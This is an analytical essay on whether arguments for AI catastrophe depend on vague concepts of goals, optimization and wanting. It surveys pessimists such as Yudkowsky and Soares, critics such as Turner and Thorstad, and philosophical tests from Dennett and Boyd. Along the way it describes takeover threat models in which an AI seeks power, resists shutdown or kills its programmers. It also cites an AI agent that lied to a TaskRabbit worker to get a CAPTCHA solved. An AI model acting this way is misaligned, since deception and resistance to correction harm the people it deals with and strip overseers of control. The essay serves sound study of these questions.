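# Can Arguments for AI Catastrophe Rest on Informal Concepts of Goals and Optimization?

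## The argument for catastrophe and the charge that its terms are vague

Some researchers, the pessimists, think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) built by methods like today's would probably cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Optimists think that such a catastrophe is unlikely or that developers can readily avoid it. The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. Yudkowsky announced in 2022 that humanity would not solve the problem of making such systems safe, and his view has changed little since, according to Lawfare. In 2025 he and Soares made their case to a general audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

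Much of the dispute is about words. Pessimists predict that advanced AI will have "goals", or that it will be an "optimizer" or a "consequentialist", but nobody has defined these terms in a way that all sides accept. Critics think the lack of agreed definitions is serious enough to defeat the argument. Pessimists reply that the terms refer to something real, and that people could reason soundly about fire long before they had chemistry.

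### The argument in five steps

The classic argument runs roughly as follows, with the disputed words in italics.

1. Developers will build AI that is far more capable than any human being.
2. AI that capable will pursue *goals*. It will be a powerful *optimizer*.
3. Its *goals* will not be the ones its developers intended.
4. Most *goals* favor gaining power and resources, and resisting correction or shutdown.
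5. An AI with such *goals* and such abilities will take control away from humans for good.

Another version of the argument, in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), has six premises, which the philosopher David Thorstad labels in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026): (1) by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful, agentic AI; (2) there will be strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned systems will seek power over humans; (5) the problem will grow until humanity is wholly disempowered; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. These premises don't use the word "goal", but Carlsmith explains misaligned behavior as unintended behavior that comes from problems with a system's objectives, so the argument still relies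 on the disputed concept.

Few critics of the vocabulary dispute the claim about capability. Their objections begin with the claim about goals, which is easiest to examine in a language-model agent. A language model is a program that continues a text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop of ordinary software. A user writes out a task, the model produces a command such as a web search or a line of code, the software executes the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until it produces a final answer. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes one such system, which gave a worker on the errand site Taskrabbit a false explanation to get him to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep machines out. The article calls this manipulation in the service of the AI's goal. "Goal" could mean the instruction in the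 text, a lasting disposition inside the model, or an observer's shorthand for what happened.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) defines an AI as exhibiting goal-oriented behavior if it "persistently modifies the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome", whether or not it has feelings or humanlike desires. This definition is usable but awkward to apply to a language model. An observer can guess at an animal's drives, such as feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that for language models it is unclear which drives to assume, or whether to assume any.

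The prediction of unintended goals rests on how developers make these systems. They train a neural network rather than write its behavior line by line. The network is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In a procedure called gradient descent, a training program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes, and moves on to the next example. A language model first learns this way to predict the next piece of a text. Later rounds of training make it more likely to produce answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. In an interview that MIRI quotes, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says that people designed the learning algorithm but do not really understand the networks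 it produces.

Pessimists infer that developers cannot choose the goals a network ends up with. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which favored the spread of genes but produced creatures with a taste for sugar and fat. There are also small laboratory cases. In one that Thorstad describes, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when it was placed in settings full of keys. He doubts that such simple cases tell us much about systems trained on a wide range of human text. His doubt is about the evidence, so no definition of "goal" would remove it.

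In this debate, optimization means steering outcomes into a small target region of what was possible. MIRI uses "optimizer" for both the process that shapes a mind and the mind that results. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against mixing these levels in *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For example, the engineers of the chess computer Deep Blue wanted to beat Garry Kasparov and become famous, but the computer's search through chess moves did not involve fame.

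The fourth step is called instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals favor the same means. A 2022 column in Quanta Magazine recounts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's illustration, a superintelligent AI with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible. MIRI's example is an AI with the goal of moving a ball up a hill. A person in the way is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall, and so is anybody who tries to switch the AI off.

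Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's statement of the thesis. The first is that power would make success more likely for a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of intelligent agents will seek power. The first does not establish the second. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The conclusion that humans will lose control requires a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering everyone else. Whether a future AI would resemble Thorstad or the paper-clip machine depends heavily on what it means to have a goal.

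### Four different complaints

Critics often run four complaints about this vocabulary together, and an answer to one can leave the rest untouched.

The bluntest charge is that the terms mean nothing. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao dismisses most popular talk about AI as philosophical nonsense, though he says he means "nonsense" neutrally. He compares it to navigating by an old map with dragons drawn on it, where the crew stocks up on anti-dragon spells and then meets storms and sharks. The charge seems too strong when applied to "goal" in MIRI's sense. A chess program that keeps working toward checkmate whatever the opponent does fits MIRI's definition and a rock does not, and people can agree on that without a theory of goals.

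A subtler fault is equivocation, the use of one word in different senses in different premises, so that each premise may be true and the conclusion still not follow. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suspects that "goal-directedness" is used this way. Her complaint is hard to reconcile with Rao's, since a word must have at least two meanings to be used in different senses.

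Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nothing could count against the claims Yudkowsky and Soares make in these terms. They also say that the pair rarely define their concepts precisely and instead explain them through stories and metaphors. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has likewise called the pessimists' case vague. But vagueness and unfalsifiability are separate faults. "It will be cold tomorrow" is vague, yet a heat wave would refute it. No observation this year could refute the claim that an AI will kill everyone in 2095, although that claim is fairly exact.

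The remaining complaint is that familiar words bring in associations that nobody has argued for. A term can have an exact technical definition and still mislead in this way, so demanding definitions would not solve the problem.

### Turner on suggestive names

Alex Turner made this complaint most fully in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024). He had himself worked on alignment, the effort to get AI systems to have the goals their developers intend. In 2021 he and his colleagues published a much-cited theorem on why AI systems might seek power, and his list of suspect terms includes "power-seeking".

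The essay borrows its method from an old memo by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. McDermott mocked programmers who named a routine UNDERSTAND and then half believed that it understood something. He thought they should name it G0034 instead and see whether they could still persuade anyone that it understood. Turner is similarly suspicious of "agent", "utility", "optimization pressure", "inner goal" and many other terms. He notes that Yudkowsky had once made a similar point about other people's AI designs.

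Turner's example of "reward" shows how the mistake might work. In reinforcement learning, a program scores what the system has done, and the training algorithm uses the score to decide how much to strengthen or weaken the computations that led there. Engineers call this score a reward, which in ordinary English means something its recipient wants. The sentence "developers train the agent to maximize reward" therefore brings to mind an animal seeking a treat, and this makes it easy to forecast that a clever AI will seize whatever issues its rewards. Turner prefers to call the score "reinforcement", and under that name the forecast needs its own argument. On his account, the reward shapes the AI during training but probably does not become what the AI pursues.

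A commenter under the essay asked Turner whether the researcher Ajeya Cotra's scenario of how training could lead to an AI takeover depends on this slip. Turner replied that Cotra does seem to rely heavily on the word "reward". The rejoinder was that her argument still stands if "reward" is replaced throughout with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". If that is right, the disagreement with Cotra is about how trained behavior carries over to new situations, and experiments can provide evidence about that.

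The best reply in the thread goes further and offers a general test of whether someone is using a term coherently, which is to ask for a typical example and walk through the argument with it. The commenter argues that this works better than asking for a definition, because most people who try to define "optimization pressure" will produce something that does not match their own sound use of it. Suppose someone says that unbounded optimization "wants" to take over the world. When asked for an example, they describe a powerful AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible and so turns every spare resource over to shoemaking. A skeptic can then raise specific objections, such as that all else may not be equal, or that perhaps nothing like current AI will ever want shoes in the relevant way.

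This test is rather good at catching associations that a word brings in unnoticed, since a number in a training program no longer seems like a treat once somebody has to describe it. It doesn't show whether gradient descent is likely to produce the shoe-loving AI.

Turner was not persuaded by another suggestion, that people should police arguments and leave language alone. He said he calls people confused only after talking with them and finding errors that mirror their words, and he estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours to such errors himself. But he also made a much larger claim in his essay, that the argument for fearing AI accidents rests in good part on "subtle word games". When a commenter objected that a list of misleading terms is little evidence for that claim, Turner agreed that he had not meant the essay to support it, though he believed it. A later version on his website,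 *Danger of suggestive terminology*, omits the "word games" sentence.

Turner stated the worry more exactly further down the thread. He accepts the easily defended claim that people will eventually have AIs that act autonomously to achieve certain tasks. But he says the classic argument relies on a claim that is harder to defend, that real systems will have a specific consequentialist structure inside, rather than any of the other structures they could have. ("Consequentialist" here means that a system selects its actions by their expected outcomes, and does not refer to the ethical theory.) Turner does not believe this second claim, and he thinks pessimists move to it from the first without visible argument.

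### Three defenses

Yudkowsky and Soares are the main defenders of the argument and its vocabulary. They and their supporters make three points.

One reply is that the terms track real structure. *The Road to Wanting* describes a pattern it calls "wantlike" behavior. An object that kept changing course to avoid ravines, and so reached the bottom of a hill every time, would show this pattern, unlike a rock that just rolls down. A thermostat shows a little of it, and a beaver mending a leak in its dam shows much more. This is a fair answer to Rao, but it does not yet answer Turner, because a pattern that includes thermostats cannot by itself imply a drive for power.

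A second defense is that the demand for definitions is unfair. One of Turner's commenters pointed out that the idea of a goal-directed optimizer came from academic decision theory, which has been useful in economics for decades despite its open problems. On that view, it is reasonable to be both worried and confused. Turner answered that the idea may be the wrong one for trained networks, however well it has worked elsewhere. Another participant argued that it would be strange to fear something one knew nothing about, but less strange the more one knew.

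The boldest defense is that useful cognition itself comes with the dangerous structure. *Learning to Want*, also in the book's supplement, argues that building AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. MIRI reasons that plans keep running into obstacles, so finishing a long and complex task takes both skill at getting around them and a disposition to keep going. Soares makes a similar claim in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, and adds that an AI trained toward some target will not necessarily want that particular target.

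If this is correct, the charge of equivocation fails, because whatever makes an AI worth paying for would also make it hard to stop. But an agent can be persistent in fixing a software bug and still stop as soon as its user tells it to. Pessimists therefore have to show that training cannot easily produce persistence at tasks without also producing resistance to being stopped.

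## What pessimists mean by goals, wanting and optimization

Pessimists have defined goals, wanting and optimization several times, usually in plain English and not always in the same way. Some definitions describe what a system does to the world, and others describe how it works inside. A system can fit one kind of definition without fitting the other. Claims about inner workings are also harder to check than claims about behavior, which an observer can check by watching the system.

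### Optimization as hitting a small target

*Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts with a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms would be a car, and most arrangements that would run as vehicles would suit a driver less well than the Corolla does. Whatever produced the Corolla therefore selected one of a very small set of arrangements from a huge number of possibilities. Yudkowsky sees planning as similar, since a chess player has many legal moves but few that win.

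Six weeks later, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky explained how to turn this picture into a number. The calculation needs a set of possible outcomes, a baseline probability for each, and a ranking from best to worst. If P is the baseline probability of getting an outcome at least as good as the actual one, then

optimization power in bits = log₂(1/P).

Suppose a program searches 1,000 flights and books the cheapest. Picking a flight uniformly at random would do as well 1 time in 1,000, and log₂ 1,000 is about 9.97, so the program exerted about 10 bits of optimization. Booking the cheapest of about a million flights would correspond to 20 bits.

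The figure moves a good deal while the ticket stays the same:

| Possible outcomes and baseline | Chance of doing as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flights, random draw | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 |
| Only the 50 flights on the right day, random draw | 1 in 50 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 flights, picked by a traveler who finds the cheapest nine times in ten | 9 in 10 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 flights plus a million worse ways to spend the day, random draw | 1 in 1,001,000 | 19.9 |
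| 1,000 flights ranked by legroom, where this one comes 600th, random draw | 600 in 1,000 | 0.7 |

The description "powerful optimizer" is incomplete without specifying the outcomes, the baseline and the ranking. The flight program gets 20 bits when the alternatives include a million idle afternoons, but it still controls only a booking. The argument for catastrophe depends on an AI being able to steer outcomes such as whether people can switch it off, and a program's score on a list of flights doesn't show that it can.

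Yudkowsky recognized much of this. He noted that people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, because their own baseline already includes a fair amount of intelligence. He also defined intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, rather than as bits in an arbitrary one. The essay's baseline is a random selection from the possible outcomes, but a summary attached to a 2012 repost uses what would have happened without the process. A thermostat on a mild day gets almost no bits by the summary's baseline, since the house would have stayed comfortable anyway, but many by the essay's, since very few random arrangements of the air in a house would be comfortable to sit in.

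Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in a comment on the earlier essay that Yudkowsky had left out how hard the target is to find. A tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if the space slopes smoothly toward it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead away from it. In reply to a similar comment, Yudkowsky said he left difficulty out on purpose because it depends on who is searching. That seems reasonable for a measure of results, but it means we can infer little from a high score about how clever whatever achieved it was.

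The economist Robin Hanson raised the more basic problem that any behavior can count as optimizing something unless there is some limit on the preferences one may assume. Yudkowsky replied that calling something an optimizer is worthwhile only if stating its preferences and its power shortens the whole description of its future behavior. "The coin wants to land heads" fails this test, because "the coin always lands heads" predicts just as much. Deep Blue passes, because a spectator can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. Yudkowsky also accepted that some processes can't be assigned a preference ranking. In evolution, for example, gene variant A can displace B, B can displace C, and C can displace A, and he said that nobody can interpret a system in such a cycle as optimizing.

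Hanson's worry therefore has a decent answer, but that answer depends on the observer. Yudkowsky granted that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict humans mechanically, without needing to mention what they want.

### Searching for what scores well

By 2021 Yudkowsky thought his usual vocabulary was confusing people, so he tried a more abstract wording when he and Ngo debated the difficulty of alignment online that September. He described consequentialism as a search for states that score highly when put through "a result function and then a result-scoring function". For example, the state might be a cat's muscle commands, the result function gives what happens in the world when the cat carries them out, and the score is high if the cat ends up with the mouse.

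Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked where in the cat this happens, since the visual cortex seems to recognize patterns without searching for anything. Yudkowsky agreed that it may do little searching, but he called the whole cat "a baby consequentialist" because it catches mice in varied surroundings. He thought a cat probably has no general planner. It has many small reflexes across its brain, which work together because evolution and the cat's own failures shaped them for catching mice, so someone who inspected the neurons one at a time would not find the consequentialism.

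This makes the concept much broader than "searching for states" suggests, since the search may have happened earlier, in evolution or training. Yudkowsky went further when Ngo asked why a system could not write plans for humans to read without being consequentialist. He answered, "What's consequentialist isn't the system that does the work, it's the work." A plan is a route to an outcome, so selecting good plans means selecting by outcome.

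Ngo then proposed a planner that solves only hypothetical problems, rather than an agent that tries to achieve things in its actual situation. Yudkowsky conceded that such a planner was coherent and would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He added that if somebody gave it a description of the real world as its hypothetical, it would become the dangerous system without any internal change. On this view, two systems could do the same kind of cognitive work but pose different risks, depending on what people connect them to and what they ask.

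### Outcome pumps, and work before engines

A commenter on the dialogue pointed out that reality only goes one way, so "possible outcomes" exist in somebody's model of the world. The commenter asked whether the possibilities Yudkowsky describes a system narrowing down are the ones we imagine or the ones the system itself considers. The same question applies to all these definitions.

The commenter proposed separate names for two kinds of system, "outcome pump" and "consequentialist". An outcome pump reliably produces a narrow outcome across the situations we think could have arisen. A consequentialist predicts and evaluates outcomes in its own model and chooses its actions accordingly, or did so at some point in its history. Competent consequentialists are outcome pumps, more or less by definition. The commenter read MIRI as making the reverse claim, that only a consequentialist can be a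 good outcome pump, and that claim needs an argument.

Yudkowsky replied that people should forget about "consequentialists" in this sense for the time being and think about powerful outcome pumps. He said they should understand the work before the engines, because the notion of work already contains nearly every key idea. The commenter suspected that physics had developed in the opposite order, with people reaching the concept of work by thinking about particular engines.

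The term "outcome pump" comes from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), where it refers to a small time machine with no mind that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair uses it to get his mother out of a burning building. He can't give it instructions in English, so he sets it to favor futures in which she is farther from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky insists that the essay is about how complicated human values are, and was never a prediction that AI would fail to understand them.

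In the 2021 dialogue, he used a similar machine to separate danger from psychology. He asked people to picture a paperclip maximizer as a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs in fact lead to more paperclips. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world whether or not the machine has feelings or drives.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI must be conscious or angry to be dangerous, but it is a much weaker guide to what training produces. The time machine has a fixed target because somebody set one, and it ranges over every physically possible future because in the story it has that power. Critics such as Turner doubt that trained networks will have any such target, or will apply it to the whole world. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence would be far weaker than the time machine, which could win a truly random lottery. Rob Bensinger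 of MIRI told the same commenter that nobody yet knows, except at a very general level, which physical properties make a system consequentialist.

### Wanting as seen from outside

Soares uses "wanting" in a behaviorist sense. He says that an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, and Soares makes no claim about the AI's internal states. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably begin to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

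The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a similar definition, in which an AI that wants something "will behave as though it wants things". Its explanation of this behavior is more demanding, because it includes anticipating obstacles as well as getting past them, and anticipation requires some kind of prediction inside the system. Elsewhere in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a simple thermostat does not predict consequences, search through possible actions or learn from what happens. They expect wantlike behavior to grow as a mind acquires these abilities, and think even small amounts of imagination and planning gave animals an advantage.

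They may be right that the outward pattern and the inner machinery tend to develop together. But that is an empirical claim, and including both in the meaning of "want" makes it look true by definition.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's more exact definition, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), is a useful comparison because it requires neither a mind nor a ranking. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a broad set of configurations (its basin of attraction) toward a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it along the way.

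His first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct it and the answer comes out the same. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after that kind of interference. A ball rolling around in a valley also qualifies, as does a tree, which keeps growing after it loses a branch. Billiard balls do not, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

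Flint suggests describing such systems by their robustness (the range and size of disturbances they survive), their duality (how far an observer can separate the part doing the optimizing from the part it acts on) and their retargetability. A system is highly retargetable if a microscopic change would point it at a different target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells can retarget a robot, but no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different valley.

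Flint contrasts his definition with Yudkowsky's approach, which starts from the improbability of the result. The computer scientist Daniel Filan had pointed out that some definitions would make a bottle cap an optimizer, since it confines the water to a small set of positions. The cap isn't an optimizer on Flint's definition, because a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

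The word "smaller" is a weak point in Flint's definition, because the size of a set of configurations, like the number of bits, depends on how one counts the configurations. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, acknowledges that no formal definition has gained acceptance and that people tend to feel they know an optimizing system when they see one.

### Six test cases

The table applies the definitions to six cases. Several entries apply Flint's and Soares's ideas to examples they did not discuss.

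| Case | Optimizing system (Flint) | Behaviorist wanting (Soares) | Compares options by predicted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat and house | Yes, within limits | A little | No |
| Sphex wasp | Yes, in normal conditions | Some | Unclear |
| Chess engine | Yes, on the board | Yes, on the board | Yes |
| Fire | Depends on the counting | Barely | No |
| Officials with a book of regulations | Where the rules foresee the disturbance | Where the rules foresee the obstacle | Not if they only follow it |
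| Language model: single step | No | No | Unclear |
| Language model: agent in a loop | Yes, for many tasks | Yes, for many tasks | At least in its written plans |

The thermostat is the easiest case. It brings a house back to between 70°F and 74°F after somebody opens a window, and it is retargetable because anyone can turn the dial. But if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely because it has no way to detect that heating no longer changes the reading.

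Sphex wasps show how much the choice of obstacle matters. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1915 that a wasp would drag a cricket to her burrow, then inspect the burrow before taking the cricket inside. When he moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and she kept doing so over forty repetitions. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the flexible wasp seems more purposeful, and they warn that nobody can tell from her neurons what she was doing. Two colonies of one species probably don't have very different minds, so a small difference inside may produce a striking difference in behavior.

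All the definitions agree on the chess engine, and Yudkowsky's 2021 wording fits it almost literally. The program considers moves, works out the positions they lead to and scores those positions. It keeps steering toward checkmate whatever the opponent plays, but it steers only what happens on the board. It won't resist an opponent who reaches for the power cord, because its search contains no moves that affect power cords. A system can be a strong consequentialist over one set of outcomes and do nothing to influence another, and none of the usual words make this clear.

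A fire in a dry barn looks like an outcome pump, because the barn burns down wherever the fire starts and even if someone stamps out a patch, though a wide enough ditch would stop the fire. The commenter who proposed the term accepted fires as examples, while noting that they are hardly retargetable. Under Flint's definition, the answer depends on how an observer describes the possibilities. If the observer sorts them into "burnt" and "standing", the fire moves the barn from many starting points to one result. If the observer counts arrangements of atoms, the ash, smoke and scattered heat can take far more forms than the barn could, so the target is larger than the starting region and the fire doesn't qualify. Flint excludes the universe as a whole, which drifts toward disorder, for the same reason. Yudkowsky's test of description length excludes the fire more simply, since fuel, heat and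 air predict its course without any reference to wanting.

The book of regulations comes from an exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky about whether minds could run on rules instead of goals. Ngo suggested that something like obedience might be as natural for a mind as maximizing paperclips. Yudkowsky responded by asking why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. His explanation was that reality is complicated, so even a simple result may require very complicated actions. A mind that observes and plans can work out those actions as it goes, but a rulebook that did equally well would need an unmanageable number of entries of the form "if you observe this, do that".

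The definitions differ most here. A large enough rulebook would produce the same behavior as a planner in every situation its writers foresaw, so it would pass any test of behavior limited to those situations. Nothing in the book compares outcomes, but its writers did so beforehand, so Yudkowsky can say that the work was consequentialist all along. His point about size is a strong argument against relying on rules alone for novel problems. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was following the dialogue, defended rules on the grounds that people prefer others to follow them, because rule-followers are easier to predict and trust, and accept some loss of competence in return.

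A language model raises most of these difficulties at once. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a separate pass through a fixed network for each. A single pass works much like the face-recognition network that Flint gives as an example of AI that is not an optimizing system. In 2021 Yudkowsky described OpenAI's early model GPT-3 as a great many memorized shallow patterns interacting, and Ngo cited it as a system that could reason somewhat without being very agentic.

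When developers run such a model in a loop, however, its behavior can fit both Flint's definition and Soares's. A coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests will read the error messages and try another fix, and if somebody deletes a file it needs, the agent may well recreate it. We can infer little from this behavior about what the network computes, because the agent might be comparing predicted outcomes or applying habits from training that happen to suit the task.

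One critic of Soares agreed that prompted models already work around obstacles to reach a target, but denied that this is the kind of wanting that arguments about AI risk require. The critic reasoned that those arguments assume people can't control or test what an AI wants, while a user can change what a prompted model pursues by typing a different instruction. A defender replied that controllability should be treated as a separate question and left out of the definition of wanting.

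The defender's usage is clearer, but it makes the second step of the argument for catastrophe much easier to establish and leaves more to be proved in the later steps. Even a coding agent that obeys an order to stop wants, in Soares's sense, to finish its task. His definition doesn't determine whether the order gives the agent a new target or is another obstacle to the old one.

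## What it takes for an informal concept to track real structure

Pessimists defend words such as "goal" by saying that these words pick out real patterns. Stated that loosely, the claim is almost impossible to disprove, because almost any word fits some pattern in almost any set of events. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Richard Boyd each published work in 1991 that helps make it testable. Dennett defended talk of beliefs and desires, and Boyd defended scientific categories that have no neat definition.

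### Dennett's compression test

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, describes several small pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. A random process then changes some of the dots, and in one picture it changes so many that nobody can see the bars. Sending a picture to someone dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett says the picture contains a real pattern if any shorter description would do, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern.

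Suppose each dot has a probability p of coming out the wrong color. By a standard result in information theory, the shortest description of the errors takes on average about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits,

plus a few more bits to state the rule about the bars. This comes to about 422 bits if 10 percent of the dots are wrong and 730 bits if 25 percent are. At 50 percent it reaches 900, and the saving disappears. A pattern can therefore be real despite many exceptions, so a few odd cases don't refute a concept.

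Observers can also reasonably differ over how much error to accept. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on the next dot using a simple rule that often fails, and Brown, who has found some order in Jones's errors and uses a more complicated rule. Both get rich. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns, but Dennett notes that nobody has ever got rich by betting on them.

Dennett's larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one fixed rule. In principle, somebody could build a working computer on a grid of roughly 10¹³ cells and have it play chess. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or by asking what a good player would do. Dennett calls the second method the intentional stance, which means treating a system as having beliefs and desires and predicting that it will act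 rationally in light of them. The method sometimes fails, since the program may play badly, but it takes far less work. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) describes a liberal standard, under which any object counts as an intentional system if people can usefully predict it this way.

Dennett also accepts the awkward consequence that two patterns can be equally real and still disagree about the cases that matter most. Brown and Jones might each have an interpretation of a woman called Ella that predicts her behavior well over the long run, but Brown's implies that she will kill herself and Jones's that she will not. Whoever is wrong can treat the failure as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order the steak or the lobster.

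The same could happen with a coding agent that nobody has yet told to stop. One observer assumes that it wants to finish its task, and another that it wants to do whatever its user currently asks. Both will predict months of debugging equally well but disagree about what the agent will do when the user tells it to stop, so their record on ordinary tasks can't settle which of them is right. Developers have an advantage over Brown and Jones because they can give the order a thousand times, and a prediction error that keeps recurring can't be treated as noise.

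### Boyd's clusters

The argument for catastrophe is about systems that nobody has built yet, so pessimists also need a reason to expect a pattern to carry over to new cases. Boyd traces this problem to John Locke, who thought that people draw the boundaries between kinds of things themselves. Suppose every sample of a substance so far has dissolved in acid. If the substance is an arbitrary category, a chemist has no reason to expect the next sample to dissolve. The inference is sound only if the chemist has reason to think that the new sample shares the hidden structure that made the others dissolve.

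Boyd concludes that useful categories have to follow the causal structure of the world. On his account, a natural kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Species are a good example. Most tigers have stripes and four legs, and these traits go together because tigers inherit them from common ancestors and breed with one another. A tiger with three legs or no stripes is still a tiger, so neither trait is necessary.

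In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991), Boyd argues that people discover the definition of a natural kind by studying it, rather than settling it by convention. He also argues that a word can refer to a kind before its users know the correct definition, as long as the kind influences how they use the word. This helps the pessimists, because "goal" could then refer to something real even without an agreed definition.

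But the word might still refer to several things that have little in common. *Nature, Agency, and the Nature of Agency* presents the philosopher Elijah Millgram's view that "agent" is like "game". Chess and hide-and-seek are both games, but no feature is common to all games, so learning that something is a game tells us little else about it.

Ian Hacking had raised a related objection, that people collectively, not nature, group things into families of this sort. In *On Boyd* (1991), he welcomed Boyd's theory of clusters, which he contrasted with family resemblance. But he resisted extending natural kinds to kinds of people, partly because people change in response to how others classify them. Something similar could happen with language models, since they learn from human writing, including writing about what AI wants.

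A concept might also meet a standard other than Boyd's. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, observed that Boyd's account was becoming the received view in the philosophy of science, but objected that it neglects many kinds. If they are right, "agent" could be useful to scientists without being a cluster in Boyd's sense.

It would be less useful to pessimists, though, because they want to infer some properties of an AI from others. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect its surroundings directly, long-term planning and acting for reasons. If one mechanism produces all of these, then seeing some of them in an AI is evidence of the rest. But if developers can build them separately, an AI that plans well may have little autonomy. Anyone who claims that useful cognition brings dangerous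 goals with it is in effect claiming that such a mechanism exists.

### Four tests

Dennett's and Boyd's ideas suggest four tests of whether an informal concept tracks something real. In the history of science, some concepts have passed these tests and others have failed.

1. Agreement: people who have not coached one another classify the same cases in the same way.
2. Cheap prediction: people who use the concept predict better than chance, and with much less effort than a full physical description would take.
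3. Extension: the predictions still work in cases unlike the ones from which people learned the concept.
4. Intervention: changing what the concept refers to changes what happens, in the expected way.

Agreement by itself is weak evidence that a concept tracks real structure, since astrologers who learned from the same books also agree. Dennett considers the possibility, which he associates with Richard Rorty, that everyday psychology seems to work only because its users encourage one another. He answers that everyday psychology, unlike astrology, predicts what people will do.

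Dennett illustrates intervention with a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passersby will affect the crowd more than changing the color of its letters. The sign attracts people by giving them a belief, so belief is the right thing to vary in an experiment.

### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in an equation and prove things about it. Fitness is indispensable in biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for it in terms of an organism's basic traits, because it depends on practically everything about the organism and its environment. Ngo called the mindset in which intelligence is like momentum "realism about rationality". He was skeptical of it, and thought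 it made other ideas seem more natural than they should, including the idea that advanced AI will very likely be an agent.

He later put the point more carefully. Some concepts work for comparisons but make no sense when taken to an extreme. One animal can be fitter than another, but it is hard to say what a perfectly fit animal would be. Similarly, one system can be more intelligent than another even if there is no such thing as perfect rationality. This is a problem for anyone who predicts the behavior of a very capable AI by asking what an ideally rational agent would do.

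Abram Demski, who worked on the theory of agency at MIRI, replied that his view was closer to the fitness side and did not depend much on the answer. Biologists gained a great deal from the theory of evolution even though fitness is messy, and he thought a comparable theory of agency would be worth having. Another participant doubted that people could build much on such a theory. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python can forget about the circuits underneath, because the addition practically always works. With a less reliable abstraction, people can draw conclusions that stay close to the evidence, but they can't rely on a long chain of reasoning. Demski pointed out that biologists had built the theory of kin selection on fitness. He added that confidence in computer security comes from arguments that make few assumptions, all very likely, and seldom requires an exact model of the attacker.

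Demski's reply seems right about research, which can start from a rough concept because part of its purpose is to improve the concept. But the argument for catastrophe needs concepts that are already good enough. It also has at least five steps. If each had a 90 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true would be about 59 percent, which would be alarming but well short of certainty.

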